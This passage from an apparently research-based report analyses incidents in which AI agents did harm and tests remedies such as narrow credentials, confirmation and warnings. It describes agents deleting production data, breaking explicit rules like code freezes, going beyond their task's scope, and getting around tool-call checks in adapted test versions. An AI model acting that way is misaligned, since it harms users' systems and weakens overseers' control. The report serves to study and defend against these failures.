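| Wrong target: the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 | 17–21% | A credential that works only in the right place, and a check on what a deletion covers |
| Unchecked authority: it took a high-impact step that a firm would normally confirm or limit | 21 | 29–44% | Approval or a cap, enforced by the target system |
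| Leaving the task's scope: it pursued its goal by going beyond the task | 10 | 21–45% | A sandbox, network limits and narrow credentials |
| Ignoring an instruction: it broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 7 | 0–30% | The same rule, enforced as a permission |

The DataTalks.Club deletion counts as a wrong-target error because the agent meant to remove duplicates but removed the live platform. A credential without access to production would have prevented the deletion. When the wrong target is in the same system, such as another customer's order, limiting the credential usually doesn't help, and the firm needs the gateway to check the details of each call.

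In one example of unchecked authority, coding agents used employees' accounts to push internal screenshots to public code repositories. The agents did roughly what their users had asked. Because they inherited the employees' permissions, the repository service could not restrict the agents more than the employees. Agents with their own identities could have been limited to private repositories.

Authority was probably too broad in more than 21 of the incidents, because Wang and colleagues used this label only when no other cause fitted. The DataTalks.Club deletion, for example, was assigned another cause, although the agent's access was also too broad. The exact order of the causes is unreliable too. When another model labeled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, its label for the cause matched the original in 55.

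In one replication, a rule failed to keep agents within their task's scope, while leaving a shared message board off their settings file worked. The replication rebuilds part of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Half of the 70 agents couldn't finish their task because a key had gone to another agent. The settings file listed the message board, which nobody had told them to use, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When the file listed a read-only copy instead, none posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other agents. That run also mentioned scoring, which may have added pressure.

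### Which remedies lowered harm

About half of the replications also ran with defenses taken from the incident report or the vendor's fix. Some ran again in a version adapted to get around the defense, for example by asking for the same data in another format. The figures combine results from all five models.

| Defense | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in adapted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or labels in the text the model reads, or a second model as monitor | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
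| Checks on tool calls, such as blocklists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Each defense ran on different incidents, so the rows don't rank the defenses. Checks on tool calls often failed in the adapted versions because they looked at the form of an action rather than its effect. In one case, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but let them through in an attached spreadsheet. The row combines blocklists with narrow credentials and spending caps, so it doesn't show that narrow credentials or spending caps are easy to get around.

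Whether an approval check prevents harm can depend on what the approval is tied to. One replication involved a tool that changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which changes whenever the description does. A firm could use the same method to notice when a connector's description changes after approval, but it wouldn't detect a change in what the tool does if the description stayed the same.

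Wang and colleagues also tested warnings, using the incidents that each model repeated most often. The warnings appeared as notes after each tool's output.

| Change | Harmful sessions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of the same length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
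| A note names the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |
| A note names both the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

The last kind of note reduced harm for every model. For the Replit rebuild, it was a warning that the tests drop the production database. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, but another model still caused harm in 62% of sessions.

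Somebody has to already know about a hazard to warn about it. If the shop knows that its tests delete live orders, it should give the tests a separate database instead of warning the agent. Warnings are more useful when the hazard can't be removed. For example, before a bulk deletion, the shop's order system could return the number of live orders affected and whether a backup exists. It could show the same text to whoever approves the deletion.

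### Would confirmation work with tired reviewers?

The simulated user prevented all harm, but unlike a human supervisor, it approved only actions that the task asked for and was unaffected by boredom or time pressure. The result is therefore closer to the best that confirmation could achieve than to what a firm should expect.

If an agent attempted a harmful step in 250 of 1,000 tasks, roughly GPT-5.6-sol's rate in the replications, the simulated user would stop all 250. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate people would stop 34 and let 216 through. In the study of 80 volunteers, participants approved 24.2% of harmful requests with the clearest prompt, and at that rate about 60 would get through.

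Real reviewers might do even worse on these incidents. The commands that Anthropic planted were clearly dangerous, but an agent in the Replit rebuild would ask to run the project's tests. Most developers would approve that, and being rested would do little to help them spot the problem unless the request mentioned the live database.

Confirmation can also keep an agent from finishing its work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with the simulated user, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without it, but the tasks differed between the two conditions, so the effect of confirmation on task completion is uncertain.

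### When the report is wrong

Before rebuilding anything, Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 (30%), usually changing a number, a date or a model name. They couldn't confirm another seven, and two conflicted with their sources.

In one of those two, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, which was due to start on November 22. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that the production company Mastiff had let the agent into its server. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, the claim came from the newspaper's sources. The program director of TV4, the channel that was to show the series, replied that no agent had "acted independently" and blamed a "human factor". Landymore pointed out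 that this didn't rule out AI involvement.

TV4's investigation later found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Some earlier coverage had contradicted itself. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup under the headline, but attributes the deletion to an agent in the body of the article.

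TV4's finding is better evidence than an unnamed source's account, although TV4 isn't a neutral investigator, since Mastiff was making the series for it. No one disputes that the backup failed. Mastiff still had the raw footage but had to edit the whole series again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. A firm that read only the first reports might have banned agents from its servers and never tested its backups.

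Even accurate incident reports often omit how the agent was set up, which is what a firm most needs to know. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents from two public databases and defines agents broadly enough to include some chatbots. The researchers found 12 types of failure, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. They think that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a firm sets up the agent as well as on the model. But the reports rarely recorded that setup consistently, including whether the agent needed approval or ran in the background, so the researchers could sort cases only into low and high autonomy.

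### Everyday coding work and the worst days

Incident collections mostly contain events that somebody thought worth publicizing. Two studies of coding agents show how much the choice of sample affects how severe the incidents appear. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search the logs of everyday sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched problem reports on GitHub about tools such as Claude Code.

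| | Everyday sessions | Problem reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories | 16,586 reports |
| Cases found | 16,118 episodes | 547 confirmed failures |
| Most severe damage | 11 episodes (0.07%) with damage that was hard to reverse | 150 failures (27%) rated critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm |
| Less severe damage | 8.44% with damage that was easy to reverse | 176 failures (32%) rated high, meaning severe but recoverable |
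| Agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 38% | 40% |

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In the problem reports, 60% of the failures were of high or critical severity, and 170 of the 547 involved data loss. People rarely file a report when an agent misunderstands a request, but many do after losing a week's work, so the 60% doesn't show how severe agents' mistakes usually are.

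Unlike the registry, the session study counts total sessions, so it can give a rate. It found about one case of hard-to-reverse damage per 1,900 sessions, but this estimate is weak. A model assigned the severity ratings, and it matched the researchers' ratings in only 64% of a test sample. If just 1% of the 1,361 cases it rated as easily reversed were actually hard to reverse, the number of hard-to-reverse cases would rise from 11 to about 25. The logs also come only from developers who chose to make them public, and they omit any damage that a developer found later or repaired without telling the agent.

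Nine of the 11 severe cases affected either the wider project, such as its shared code history, or an outside system. When agents that run from a command line did damage, it reached beyond the immediate code and task in 41% of episodes, compared with 16% for agents inside a code editor. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because command-line agents do a wider range of things, including deployment. The two groups used different products and did different work, so the interface may not be the cause.

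Developers were often the control that worked, and that control is missing when an agent works overnight with nobody there to object. Among problems that the logs showed were resolved, the agent fixed 91% only after the developer objected and corrected 3% on its own.

Over 65% of the problem reports arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Hasan and Biswas take this as a reason for stricter limits on tasks that change the state of a system. The advice is sensible, but the figure doesn't show that these tasks fail more often, because developers may give agents more of this work.

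In one of the reports, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and created services the developer didn't need. Nothing broke, so the developer only found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. The database alone would have reached a $50 monthly spending limit in four days.
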